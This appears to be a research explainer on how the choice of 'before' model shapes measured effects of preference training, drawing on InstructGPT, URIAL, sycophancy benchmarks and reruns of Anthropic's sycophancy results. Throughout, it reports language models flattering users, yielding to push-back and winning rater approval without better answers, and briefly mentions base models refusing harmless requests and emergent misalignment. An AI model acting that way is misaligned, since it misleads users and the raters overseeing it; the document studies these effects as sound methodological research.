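# Choosing the reference model in before-and-after studies of preference training

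## What does a before-and-after study of preference training compare?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward responses that people, or models standing in for people, judge to be better. Technical papers usually call this preference optimization. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI said it used to train ChatGPT. But a rater may approve of an answer because it sounds confident or flatters the person asking, and training on that approval can make a model more confident-sounding or flattering without improving its answers. Researchers call this exploitation of raters.

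A before-and-after study of preference training measures the training's effect by comparing the trained model with a model from before the training, called the reference model. There are usually several candidates, because a chat model goes through a number of training stages and some developers publish a saved copy, or checkpoint, after each one. The choice matters because the same trained model can be more sycophantic (more given to agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) than one of its earlier checkpoints and less sycophantic than another.

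### The training pipeline

In pretraining, the first stage, developers train a neural network on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its weights so that it gives higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a base model, which continues text but does not consistently answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B produced the name George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, gambling legislation and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

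Many developers add a mid-training phase, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes as training the model on a smaller mix of higher-quality data before any later training. The result still counts as a base model, but the mix may include instructions and dialogues, so a recent base model may already have been trained on a lot of text that resembles a chat assistant's responses.

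Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model $\pi_\theta$ on prompts $x$ paired with example responses $y$, raising the log-probability of each example response, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The resulting model, called the SFT checkpoint, answers in the format of an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for SFT of InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. SFT datasets have since grown, and Lambert puts the figure for Tülu 3 at about a million examples.

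Preference optimization replaces examples with comparisons: for one prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In classic RLHF the developers first fit a reward model $r$ to these comparisons by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The difference between two scores then stands for the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to the other. Next the language model writes its own responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. (A reward model can also simply pick the best of several responses from an unchanged model, which is known as best-of-n sampling.) Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and takes gradient steps on the chosen and rejected responses themselves.

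Many pipelines now end with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Tülu 3 used roughly 10,000 prompts for this stage. The released model is therefore often a later checkpoint than the preference-optimized one, and anyone who uses it as the "after" condition also measures the effects of RLVR.

The order of the training stages also varies. In Lambert's account, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was trained with a small SFT run, then large-scale RLVR, then SFT on about 800,000 samples, and only then with reward models for general preferences. The data for the second SFT run came from a checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning. "The model before preference optimization" is therefore a much less neutral baseline for R1 than it was for models in 2022.

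### Two meanings of "reference model"

Papers on training algorithms use "reference model" for something else. PPO, as developers apply it to language models, seeks the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of a frozen model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A large $\beta$ keeps the two close together and a small one leaves more room to chase reward. The frozen model also appears in the DPO loss,

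$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

which falls as the chosen response gains probability, relative to the frozen model, faster than the rejected one does. A better name for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, "policy" being the reinforcement-learning word for a model that acts.

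Researchers can replace the study's reference model without changing the trained model, because the replacement affects only what they subtract from the trained model's score. Replacing the reference policy requires a new training run, which produces a different trained model.

The "before" model and the reference policy are easy to confuse because the SFT checkpoint that training starts from often serves as both. InstructGPT is an exception. The SFT model that Ouyang and colleagues evaluated had trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs (passes through the data). The PPO runs started from another SFT model, trained for 2 epochs on the demonstrations with 10% pretraining data mixed in, and this second model was also the reference policy. Their comparison of SFT with PPO is therefore not quite a comparison of one model before and after one stage. They also tried plain GPT-3 as the reference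 policy, to try to fix the losses that RLHF had caused on standard language benchmarks, and got similar results.

Some algorithms have no reference policy. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO and DPO with one of these, SimPO, whose loss depends only on the current model's length-normalized probabilities and a target margin. A study of SimPO still needs a "before" model, and *Value Drifts* uses the checkpoint at the start of each training phase. It reports how the model's stances on topics such as immigration differ between that checkpoint and the one at the end of the phase. The paper uses terms loosely when it calls PPO's reference policy "the base model", since preference optimization in its pipeline comes after SFT.

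### What the studies measure

Once there are two models to compare, a researcher needs an outcome to compare them on. Five come up again and again:

- Approval is the share of a model's responses that raters accept. In head-to-head comparisons it becomes a win rate, the share of pairs in which raters prefer this model's response to the other's.
- Correctness is the share of responses that are right according to something other than the raters' impression, such as an answer key.
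- Evaluation error is the share of responses on which the raters' verdict is wrong in either direction.
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that raters accept as correct.
- The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model gives way to or flatters the user. The definition varies between benchmarks.

The first four hang together arithmetically. Let $c$ be correctness, $t$ the share of right answers that raters accept, and $f$ the false positive rate. Then

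$$\text{approval} = ct + (1-c)f, \qquad \text{evaluation error} = c(1-t) + (1-c)f.$$

Approval can therefore rise because more answers are right (as long as raters accept right answers more often than wrong ones), because raters recognize right answers more readily, or because raters accept wrong answers more often. Only the last points to exploitation of raters, and a study that measures only approval can't distinguish it from the other two. The false positive rate can also rise without exploitation, because a more capable model gets the easy questions right and its remaining errors fall on harder questions, where raters are easier to fool anyway.

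Yang and colleagues use three benchmarks that define sycophancy differently. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one after the user pushes back. Another measures how often the model sides with an opinion the user has just stated. The third scores advice for traits such as emotional validation and unwillingness to challenge the user's premise. A model can score high on one and middling on another, so a report that sycophancy went up is hard to interpret without knowing both the benchmark and the reference model.

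### Stage changes add up

Call the checkpoints of one lineage $m_0, m_1, \dots, m_k$, from base model to release, and let $Y(m)$ be the score of checkpoint $m$ on some outcome. Then

$$Y(m_k) - Y(m_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big[Y(m_i) - Y(m_{i-1})\big],$$

because every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This is bookkeeping and needs no theory of training. It does need the same questions and the same judges throughout, and it works for differences between rates, not for ratios or win rates. Nor does it make each term a fixed property of its stage: what DPO changes may depend on which SFT run came before it.

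Still, the identity shows why the choice of reference matters. In an invented example, raters without an answer key judge 200 answers from each of three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Correctness | Approval | Evaluation error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with a prompt | 40% | 55% | 39% | 45% |
| SFT checkpoint | 50% | 57% | 23% | 30% |
| Preference-optimized model | 50% | 68% | 27% | 45% |

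Suppose the base model gives answers without working, which raters struggle to check, so they accept 54 of its 120 wrong answers. SFT teaches the model to show its working, which makes mistakes visible, and raters now accept only 30 out of 100 wrong answers. Preference optimization then improves the prose without fixing the mistakes, and raters accept 45 out of 100.

A researcher who uses the base model as the reference reports good results. Correctness is up 10 points, approval is up 13, raters make fewer errors, and the false positive rate is unchanged. With the SFT checkpoint as the reference, correctness is unchanged, approval is up 11 points, raters make more errors, and the false positive rate is up 15 points, which looks very much like exploitation. Both comparisons are valid, but only the second isolates the last stage of training. The first covers everything after pretraining, so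 the 15-point rise in the false positive rate during the last stage is cancelled out by a 15-point fall before it.

On the push-back benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, abandoned correct answers at a rate of 78.4% as a base model, 60.5% after SFT, 63.8% after DPO and 67.9% after RLVR. The changes at each stage were −17.9, +3.3 and +4.1 points, for a total of −10.5. The released model is less sycophantic than its base model but more sycophantic than its SFT checkpoint, and DPO accounts for less than half of the rise since SFT.

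### InstructGPT and its graded references

The InstructGPT paper was the first well-known study to compare one trained model with several reference models. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for SFT and ranked sets of four to nine responses for the reward model. The researchers then ran PPO on 31,000 further prompts. InstructGPT is the name of the version that mixed some pretraining updates into PPO to protect general abilities.

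Labelers judged responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The reference models were plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt (a prefix meant to put it into an instruction-following mode) and the SFT model. Labelers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, then the SFT model, and rated the PPO model highest.

The same 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model won 85% (±3 points) of comparisons against plain GPT-3 and 71% (±4 points) against GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt. Log-odds represent the gap more fairly than percentages because the reward model's preferences add and subtract on that scale. A win rate of 85% corresponds to log-odds of 1.73 and one of 71% to 0.90, so a good prompt, without any training, closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

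The win rate does not drop again against the SFT model, although one would expect it to. Ouyang and colleagues report 73.4%, plus or minus 2, against their "baseline", which they define elsewhere as the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Taken literally, this makes SFT slightly easier to beat than the few-shot prompt, even though they rank SFT higher. The margins of error overlap, so the two were probably about equally hard to beat. The 73.4% figure is the relevant measure of what preference optimization adds, and it is still a large advantage.

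Two details of the set-up probably made these references stronger. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good few-shot prefixes for GPT-3, and the team used the one that earned the highest reward-model score. The team also used reward-model scores to choose the final SFT checkpoint. Loss on held-out demonstrations, the usual measure, showed overfitting after one epoch, but reward scores and human ratings kept improving, so the team trained for longer. Preference judgments had thus already helped to select the "before" models, and a study with carelessly chosen references would most likely have reported a bigger effect. The test prompts could have made the effect look bigger, since customers had written them for instruction-following models, but when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the evaluation on prompts sent to plain GPT-3, the results did not change significantly.

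The same paper also reports results on correctness rather than approval, and there the sign of the change depends on the reference model. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In one condition, the prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. GPT-3 gave true answers 43.8% of the time, the SFT model 85.2% and InstructGPT 61.0%. InstructGPT was therefore 17 percentage points more truthful than GPT-3 but 24 points less truthful than the SFT model.

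The SFT model seems to have got its high score largely by declining to answer. Only 20.6% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 24.2% for GPT-3 and 31.5% for InstructGPT, so InstructGPT beats both references on this stricter measure. The PPO model without the pretraining updates scored 94.4% for truth in the same condition, so the sign of the measured change also depends on which trained model is used as the "after" model.

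Researchers with access to more checkpoints have since used a much longer series of reference models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures 13 checkpoints from 5 lineages, from base model to release. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) still compares a fixed final model with varying references, but uses 741 checkpoints across 30 lineages, 504 of them saved during pretraining.

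## What happens when the reference is a prompted base model?

A base model comes before both SFT and preference optimization, so it seems the natural "before" condition. However, researchers usually have to prompt it to get answers, and the choice of prompt can shift the baseline by as much as the training under study shifts the trained model.

### What a base model does with a bare question

A base model may follow a bare question with an answer or with another question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual outcomes: the model repeats the question, invents further ones, adds background, or gives an incoherent or unhelpful answer. In an example from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a base model follows a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe. The paper also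 reports that base models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Even after a good answer, the model may go on to write the user's next message and then reply to it.

Some base models answer questions more often than others. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to six base models and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. Without a template (fixed wording placed around the question), DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, perhaps because their pretraining data included questions paired with answers.

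A reference model that rambles loses almost every comparison. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two responses is better, Hewitt and colleagues found that the base model Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of comparisons against a copy fine-tuned on only 1,030 example responses, with no preference optimization. When a study compares a preference-optimized model with a bare base model, the win rate therefore starts close to 100%, and a little SFT would have produced most of it.

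Rambling also defeats blinding, because raters can tell which response came from the base model. In Anthropic's early experiments, described in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) randomized the on-screen position of each model's response and slowed every model to the speed of the slowest so that raters couldn't identify the larger models by their speed. They still left unprompted models out of the human comparisons, because they would probably not have kept to the dialogue format or stopped in the right place.

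Automatic scorers also have trouble with base models' answers. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) reports giving political orientation tests to base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The base models scored near the political center, as did a fake model that picked its answers at random. Many of the responses were incoherent, and the automatic scorer agreed only moderately with human readers about which option each response matched (a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If a trained model shows a clear political leaning, the training may have created it or only made the answers coherent enough to score.

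### Ways to get answers from a base model

Askell and colleagues used a prompt that looks like a transcript of an assistant at work. Two of the researchers wrote its 14 fictional conversations, which total about 4,600 words. When a new question followed, the model continued in the same manner. Raters seemed to like the responses less when the prompt contained only one conversation.

A long prompt uses up part of the context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) and costs computation on every question. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains the effect of the prompt into the weights. If $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ the prompt and $X$ text from a large corpus, the new model $p_\theta$ minimizes

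$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

The context-distilled model learns to predict without the prompt what the original model predicts with it. This differs from fine-tuning on the text of the prompt. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't begin by predicting 64. Raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so the two were close. But the distilled model is no longer a base model, and it keeps the assistant's manner when a researcher removes the prompt.

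Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, needs only three worked examples and a set of rules. They devised it after measuring how much tuning changes a model's choice of each token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable token, and checked how the base model ranked each chosen token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked it first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", and words of apology or refusal. The two models differed most at the start of a response.

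At every position, the base model is continuing text that the chat model wrote, so the 77.7% doesn't show how similar the base model's own answer would be. Hewitt and colleagues add that the other 22.3% may be hard to get right. They compare this to chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it could still be very difficult to work out which moves to change and how. A small share of tokens can also have a large effect on raters. An opening such as "Great question" may win approval without changing any facts in the answer, so exploitation of raters could occur largely through stylistic tokens.

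Lin and colleagues found that base models with URIAL matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat on their own test set. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports weaker results across more models. It uses MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. Llama-2-70B with URIAL nearly equaled its official chat version, at 7.11 against 7.20, but Llama-3-70B reached only 6.40 against 8.74. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on first turns and 5.04 on second turns, while the released GPT-4 scored about 9 on both. URIAL's examples contain only one turn each, and when Zhao and colleagues extended them to two, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Weak second-turn performance matters for sycophancy tests in which the user pushes back, because the sycophancy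 being tested for would appear in the second turn.

Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings, the rules for picking each token from the model's probabilities. With those settings (always take the most probable token, and penalize repetition), Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The chat version's score changed little across the settings they tried. Sampling both models at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, would therefore put the base model at a disadvantage even though the settings are identical.

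Hewitt and colleagues found that small changes can make a base model behave somewhat like a chat model. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on responses without the instructions, its win rate against the instruction-tuned copy rose from 2.4% to 43.3%. Training only on poems brought it to 22.9%. Without changing the weights, they then adjusted the base model's token probabilities with three hand-written rules that slowly raise the probability of ending the response, penalize repeated tokens, and change the probabilities of 15 particular words throughout. This raised the base model's win rate to 24.4%, closing about 70% of the gap to parity on the log-odds scale. Without the rule about ending, the win rate fell to 10.4%.

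They offer an explanation for this. The base model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to another instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. The base model could already match responses to instructions, but it gave even more probability to text that wasn't a response. Much of the advantage over a bare base model may come from stopping at the right point and avoiding unwanted repetition, which has little to do with preferences between two proper answers.

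### The prompt is itself a treatment

A prompt that fixes the format also affects the model's manner. The assistant in Askell and colleagues' 14 conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations shows it refusing a dangerous request, yet models given the prompt often avoided harmful behavior and produced less toxic text. If the prompt can make models more cautious without any examples of caution, it may well also make them more agreeable, since the assistant is agreeable throughout the conversations.

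URIAL goes further in this direction. Lin and colleagues noticed that people often disliked the responses produced with plain examples, even when those responses had no factual errors, so they rewrote the examples. Each one now affirms the user's query, works through a detailed list, and closes with an engaging summary. The rewriting was meant to raise approval separately from correctness, which is the effect that a study of rater exploitation tries to measure. If the prompted base model already gets higher approval this way, subtracting its score hides part of preference training's effect.

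Zhao and colleagues tested parts of the URIAL prompt separately, and their results suggest that models learn mainly from how the example answers look. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 on first turns when given the example answers without their questions, almost as much as with the complete examples (6.99). With the questions but not the answers, it scored 5.90, which is worse than with no examples (6.52). Its score fell to 4.13 when the questions were paired with answers from other kinds of task, which made the style wrong too.

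Even a couple of tokens can change how a base model responds to requests. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first few tokens of a base model's response and let it write the rest. When Olmo-3-7B had to start with an apology, it tended to refuse harmless and harmful requests alike. Starting with "Okay" and a comma made it refuse less and give more harmful responses to unsafe requests. With a full stop and a blank line before the "Okay", its refusals became more selective and closer to those of the fine-tuned versions. A researcher could therefore make later training appear to have increased or reduced refusals by choosing different opening tokens for the base model.

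The direction of the error depends on the outcome being measured. A bare base model gets low approval because of the format of its answers, which exaggerates the gain in approval from training. A flattering prompt raises the baseline level of sycophancy, which can make an increase from training look smaller or even like a decrease. GPT-3's gain from the few-shot prefix in the InstructGPT study could reflect a better format, a more pleasing manner or both.

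Choosing bland examples is one partial remedy. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) describes a long prompt of neutral questions and answers, which shows a base model that its task is to answer. But examples on neutral topics can still be polite or deferential, so it would help to run several prompts that differ in manner, perhaps one curt, one warm and one in which the assistant sometimes disagrees. If the base model's sycophancy rate varies by 20 points across these prompts, a 10-point difference after training is weak evidence that training had an effect. Giving the trained model the same prompt removes one difference between the conditions, but the prompt may still help the base model more.

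For some questions, the two models can't be given identical wording. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) points out that a prompt like "I believe the answer is B" relies on the convention that "I" is the user and "you" is the model. Chat training installs that convention. The researchers therefore had to rephrase the user's opinion for the base model and present the whole prompt as plain text to complete, so the prompt changed along with the model.

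### Discarding incoherent outputs

Researchers often discard bad outputs and compute rates on the rest. The discarded outputs are seldom a random sample, so this can bias the rates. A base model is more likely to become incoherent on a hard question, and hard questions are also where a model has the least reason to resist the user's opinion.

In an invented example, a user states a wrong opinion before each of 200 questions, half of them easy and half hard. The researcher keeps only the coherent responses.

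| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, coherent responses | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| Base model, sides with the user | 18 (20%) | 18 (60%) | 36 (30%) |
| Trained model, coherent responses | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 200 of 200 |
| Trained model, sides with the user | 20 (20%) | 60 (60%) | 80 (40%) |

The apparent rise in the sycophancy rate from 30% to 40% after training comes entirely from the filter, which removed 70 hard questions from the base model's results. The two models have the same rate as each other on easy questions, and also on hard ones. Comparing them on only the 120 questions that the base model answered coherently would give about 30% for each.

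Matching the questions in this way helps only if the filter depends on the question. If the base model tends to ramble when it is about to flatter the user, the kept responses are unrepresentative even within each kind of question. Any of the 80 discarded responses might have been flattering or not, so the base model's rate over all 200 questions is between 18% (36 of 200) and 58% (116 of 200). A study can at least report how many responses it discarded, so that readers can work out these bounds.

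Filters of this kind are common in research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that gave 150 responses to each of 8 prompts. An automatic judge rated 918 of the 1,200 responses as coherent and 54 of those as misaligned. The paper reports a misalignment rate of 5.88% of coherent responses, which is 4.5% of all responses. The protocol in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) also excludes clear refusals. That could matter a good deal when comparing a model before and after preference training, because if the model learns to refuse more often, its later rate would be based on a smaller and different set of prompts.

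### Scoring probabilities or scoring text

Researchers can also avoid incoherent text by asking multiple-choice questions and measuring probabilities instead of generating answers. They end the prompt just before the letter of the answer and read off the probability the model gives to each letter. This works even if a base model can't hold a conversation, and it leaves no incoherent responses to discard.

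Scoring first-token probabilities works less well for chat models. *"My Answer is C"* (2024) found that these probabilities heavily misrepresent what instruction-tuned models go on to write, especially on sensitive questions that they may refuse. The probabilities were also more sensitive to prompt format than the text was. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the text answers of instruction-tuned models held up better than their first-token answers when the researchers altered the questions, except in Mistral, where the two matched and were equally robust. Scoring text penalizes the base model for its format, while scoring probabilities may record an answer that the chat model would never give. Reporting both at least shows whether the sign of the effect depends on the scoring method.

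A study can also summarize probabilities in more than one way. Suppose a model gives the option that agrees with the user a probability of 0.6 on every question. Its average probability of agreeing is 60%, but the agreeing option is the more probable one on 100% of questions. If a study reports only the second number, a slight preference for agreeing can look like total sycophancy.

### The dispute over sycophancy at zero RLHF steps

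These problems all came up in a dispute over *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic. Each of its sycophancy questions starts with a short biography that reveals the user's view on a topic such as politics or natural language processing research, then asks the model to choose an answer. Larger models chose the answer that matched the user's view far more often, and the number of RLHF steps made little difference. Models with zero steps, which the paper describes as pretrained language models, were about as sycophantic as the rest. Perez and colleagues suggested that this may be because internet text contains many conversations between people who already agree.

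If base models generally behave like this, this kind of sycophancy doesn't originate in RLHF, and a comparison with the base model will show almost no effect. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found the result strange, because nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant character shares the user's opinions. He ran the NLP questions on OpenAI's models, using samples of 200 to 400 questions, and measured the average probability of the agreeing answer. Each question has two options, so an average of 50% means no lean.

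| Model | Training | Agreement with the user | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| curie | Base | 48% | 45–51% |
| davinci | Base | 49% | 47–52% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base | 57% | 55–60% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | 53% | 51–55% |
| text-curie-001 | FeedME | 46% | 42–50% |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME | 60% | 57–63% |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 95% | 93–96% |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO | 93% | 90–95% |

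FeedME was OpenAI's name for supervised training on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated highly. The base models were close to 50%, contrary to the Anthropic result. But the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the sycophancy, since text-davinci-002 reached 95% without it. The figure for text-davinci-001 was much lower, so the type of fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation. nostalgebraist guessed that OpenAI had used different human feedback data for the later models.

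He repeated the analysis more carefully in 2023, including OpenAI's newly released base models. The older base model davinci now agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, and the new davinci-002 did so 53.5% of the time. Other researchers proposed several explanations for the gap between the two laboratories' results, and he tested two of them.

The first difference was the statistic. Perez and colleagues had counted how often the agreeing answer was the more probable one, which can turn a slight preference into a large effect. When nostalgebraist used that statistic, his results stayed very similar. The second difference was the prompt. His had ended just before the letter of the answer, whereas Anthropic's published format had the assistant begin by saying, roughly, that it believed the best answer was the one that followed. With the longer ending, davinci rose to 56.7% and davinci-002 fell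 to 52.6%. Across models, the changes were small and went in both directions.

Perez, when asked, said that the paper had used no context distillation, before RLHF or anywhere else. This addresses the remaining suspicion that Anthropic's "zero steps" model wasn't a base model. The suspicion arose because Anthropic's RLHF work at the time had started from a model context-distilled from the prompt with the 14 polite conversations, and such a model might well have learned to agree with users before any RLHF.

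The disagreement therefore stands, and model size is unlikely to explain it, because davinci, at 175 billion parameters, was larger than Anthropic's models. Results from a third laboratory fall in between. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested Google's PaLM models on sycophancy tasks from the same paper and found that sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by a further 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which used no preference judgments, raised it again. One reader of nostalgebraist's results suggested that the pretraining data might matter, because people mostly agree on some websites and mostly argue on others, and a base model may imitate whichever the prompt resembles. None of the reruns tested this. Until someone does, a sycophancy rate measured on one laboratory's base model is poor evidence about another's.

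### Inflated gains in research on reasoning

The clearest evidence that a badly prompted baseline can exaggerate the gains from training comes from reinforcement learning on reasoning, which uses checked answers or other automatic rewards rather than preferences. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers that claimed improvements from new reinforcement learning methods, some of which used random rewards or no external reward. Most of the papers reported a score for the model before training that was well below the score in the developer's own release or in standardized evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model did when properly evaluated. The likely causes were the wrong prompt format, a program that failed to find the answer in the response, an unsuitable temperature, a token limit that was too low, or a lack of examples in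 the prompt.

One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It gave the starting model's accuracy as about 49%, but Chandak and colleagues cite an evaluation that found about 64%, which would reduce the gain to about 6 points.

That subtraction mixes two evaluation methods, and a better method might have raised the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues agreed that ideally someone should rerun both models under one set-up, but as far as they knew, the trained weights weren't public. They also conceded that comparing a trained model without examples to a base model with examples isn't entirely fair, but argued that any method said to improve reasoning should beat adding a few examples to the prompt. Their evidence shows that the reported gains are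 unreliable, but it doesn't show that the training did nothing.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the prompt alone can change the same starting model's score. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.0% with the template from DeepSeek's R1-Zero work, 50.6% with Qwen's own mathematics template, 61.6% with four worked examples and 69.0% with just the question. A study that used the R1-Zero template for its reference would start from zero, and reinforcement learning could then appear to produce a large improvement by restoring an ability that the template had suppressed.

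Wang and colleagues came even closer to separating a change in ability from a change in how a response begins. Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of the MATH-500 problems by default and 78% when its response had to begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". A version trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model solved 75%. In the researchers' own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of that opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and the base model was about as accurate as the trained one when it continued openings that the trained one had written. Extra length doesn't explain the result, since some other openings produced about twice as many tokens and scored below the default. The researchers tested 20 candidate openings on 30 training problems and chose the one whose sampled answers agreed most, without using the answer key. The 78% baseline depends on this small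 search, and few base models used as references get even that much help.

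## Can a base or supervised model already carry the effects of preference training?

Even with a good prompt, a base model isn't a clean "before" condition if it has learned from text that preference-trained models wrote. Pretraining and mid-training data may contain instructions, dialogues and chat-model output, and developers may later use chat models to write the example responses for SFT. Either way, the new model can pick up habits that another model got from preference training, before it has had any preference training itself. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* calls this "direct inertia", meaning that one language model passes behavior to a later one without anyone deciding that it should.

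### Instructions and chat-model text before SFT

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 3 models, breaks down their 100-billion-token mid-training mix. About 6% is instruction data, with 1.1 billion tokens from the Tülu 3 SFT dataset and 5 billion from FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions. About 8% is synthetic reasoning traces, some from Gemini. About 14% is synthetic questions and answers, for which GPT-4o-mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions and Qwen2.5 32B Instruct wrote questions and answers about Wikipedia passages.

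Some of this material is much more likely than the rest to carry the effects of preference training. Training on FLAN teaches a model to respond to instructions, but most of FLAN's answers come from datasets older than ChatGPT. Multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4o-mini offer little opportunity for flattery. SFT conversations are the most likely to carry these effects because they show an assistant talking to a user.

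The developers included instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for later training. They also fine-tuned checkpoints from candidate mixes and tested the results, so performance after SFT influenced the choice of base model. They separated the messages in the Tülu 3 conversations with blank lines instead of special chat markers, so a researcher who prompts the base model with a plain-text dialogue may be using a format close to one it was trained on.

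OLMo 3 is not the only base model trained on such data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN in OLMo 2's mid-training mix. Commenters on the post *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models. For most released base models, outsiders can't check how much of the corpus is data of this kind.

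### How yielding develops across 30 lineages

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* offers the most detailed evidence on when models begin to yield to users. It covers lineages from 10 model families, including OLMo 2 and 3, Tülu 3, Apertus, K2-Horizon, SmolLM3 and Qwen3. In each trial, the user gives a short first-person account, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asks whether this was morally wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict, and run each of 240 accounts once with each verdict. The user then disagrees, agrees, asks something like "Are you sure?" or makes a neutral remark. The researchers measure the probability of each verdict in the assistant's next answer.

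The paper's main measure of capitulation is

$$S_{\text{op}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\big[\text{flip}(r, \text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(r, \text{neutral})\big],$$

where $r$ runs over the two planted verdicts and flip is the probability that the second verdict differs from the planted one. A score of 0.5 means that an opposing opinion makes a reversal 50 percentage points more likely than a neutral remark does. The paper also measures deference, the extent to which the second verdict follows the side that the user states when the planted verdict stays the same. Because half of the planted verdicts are wrong, a reversal may correct a mistake, so these are measures of yielding and not of lost accuracy.

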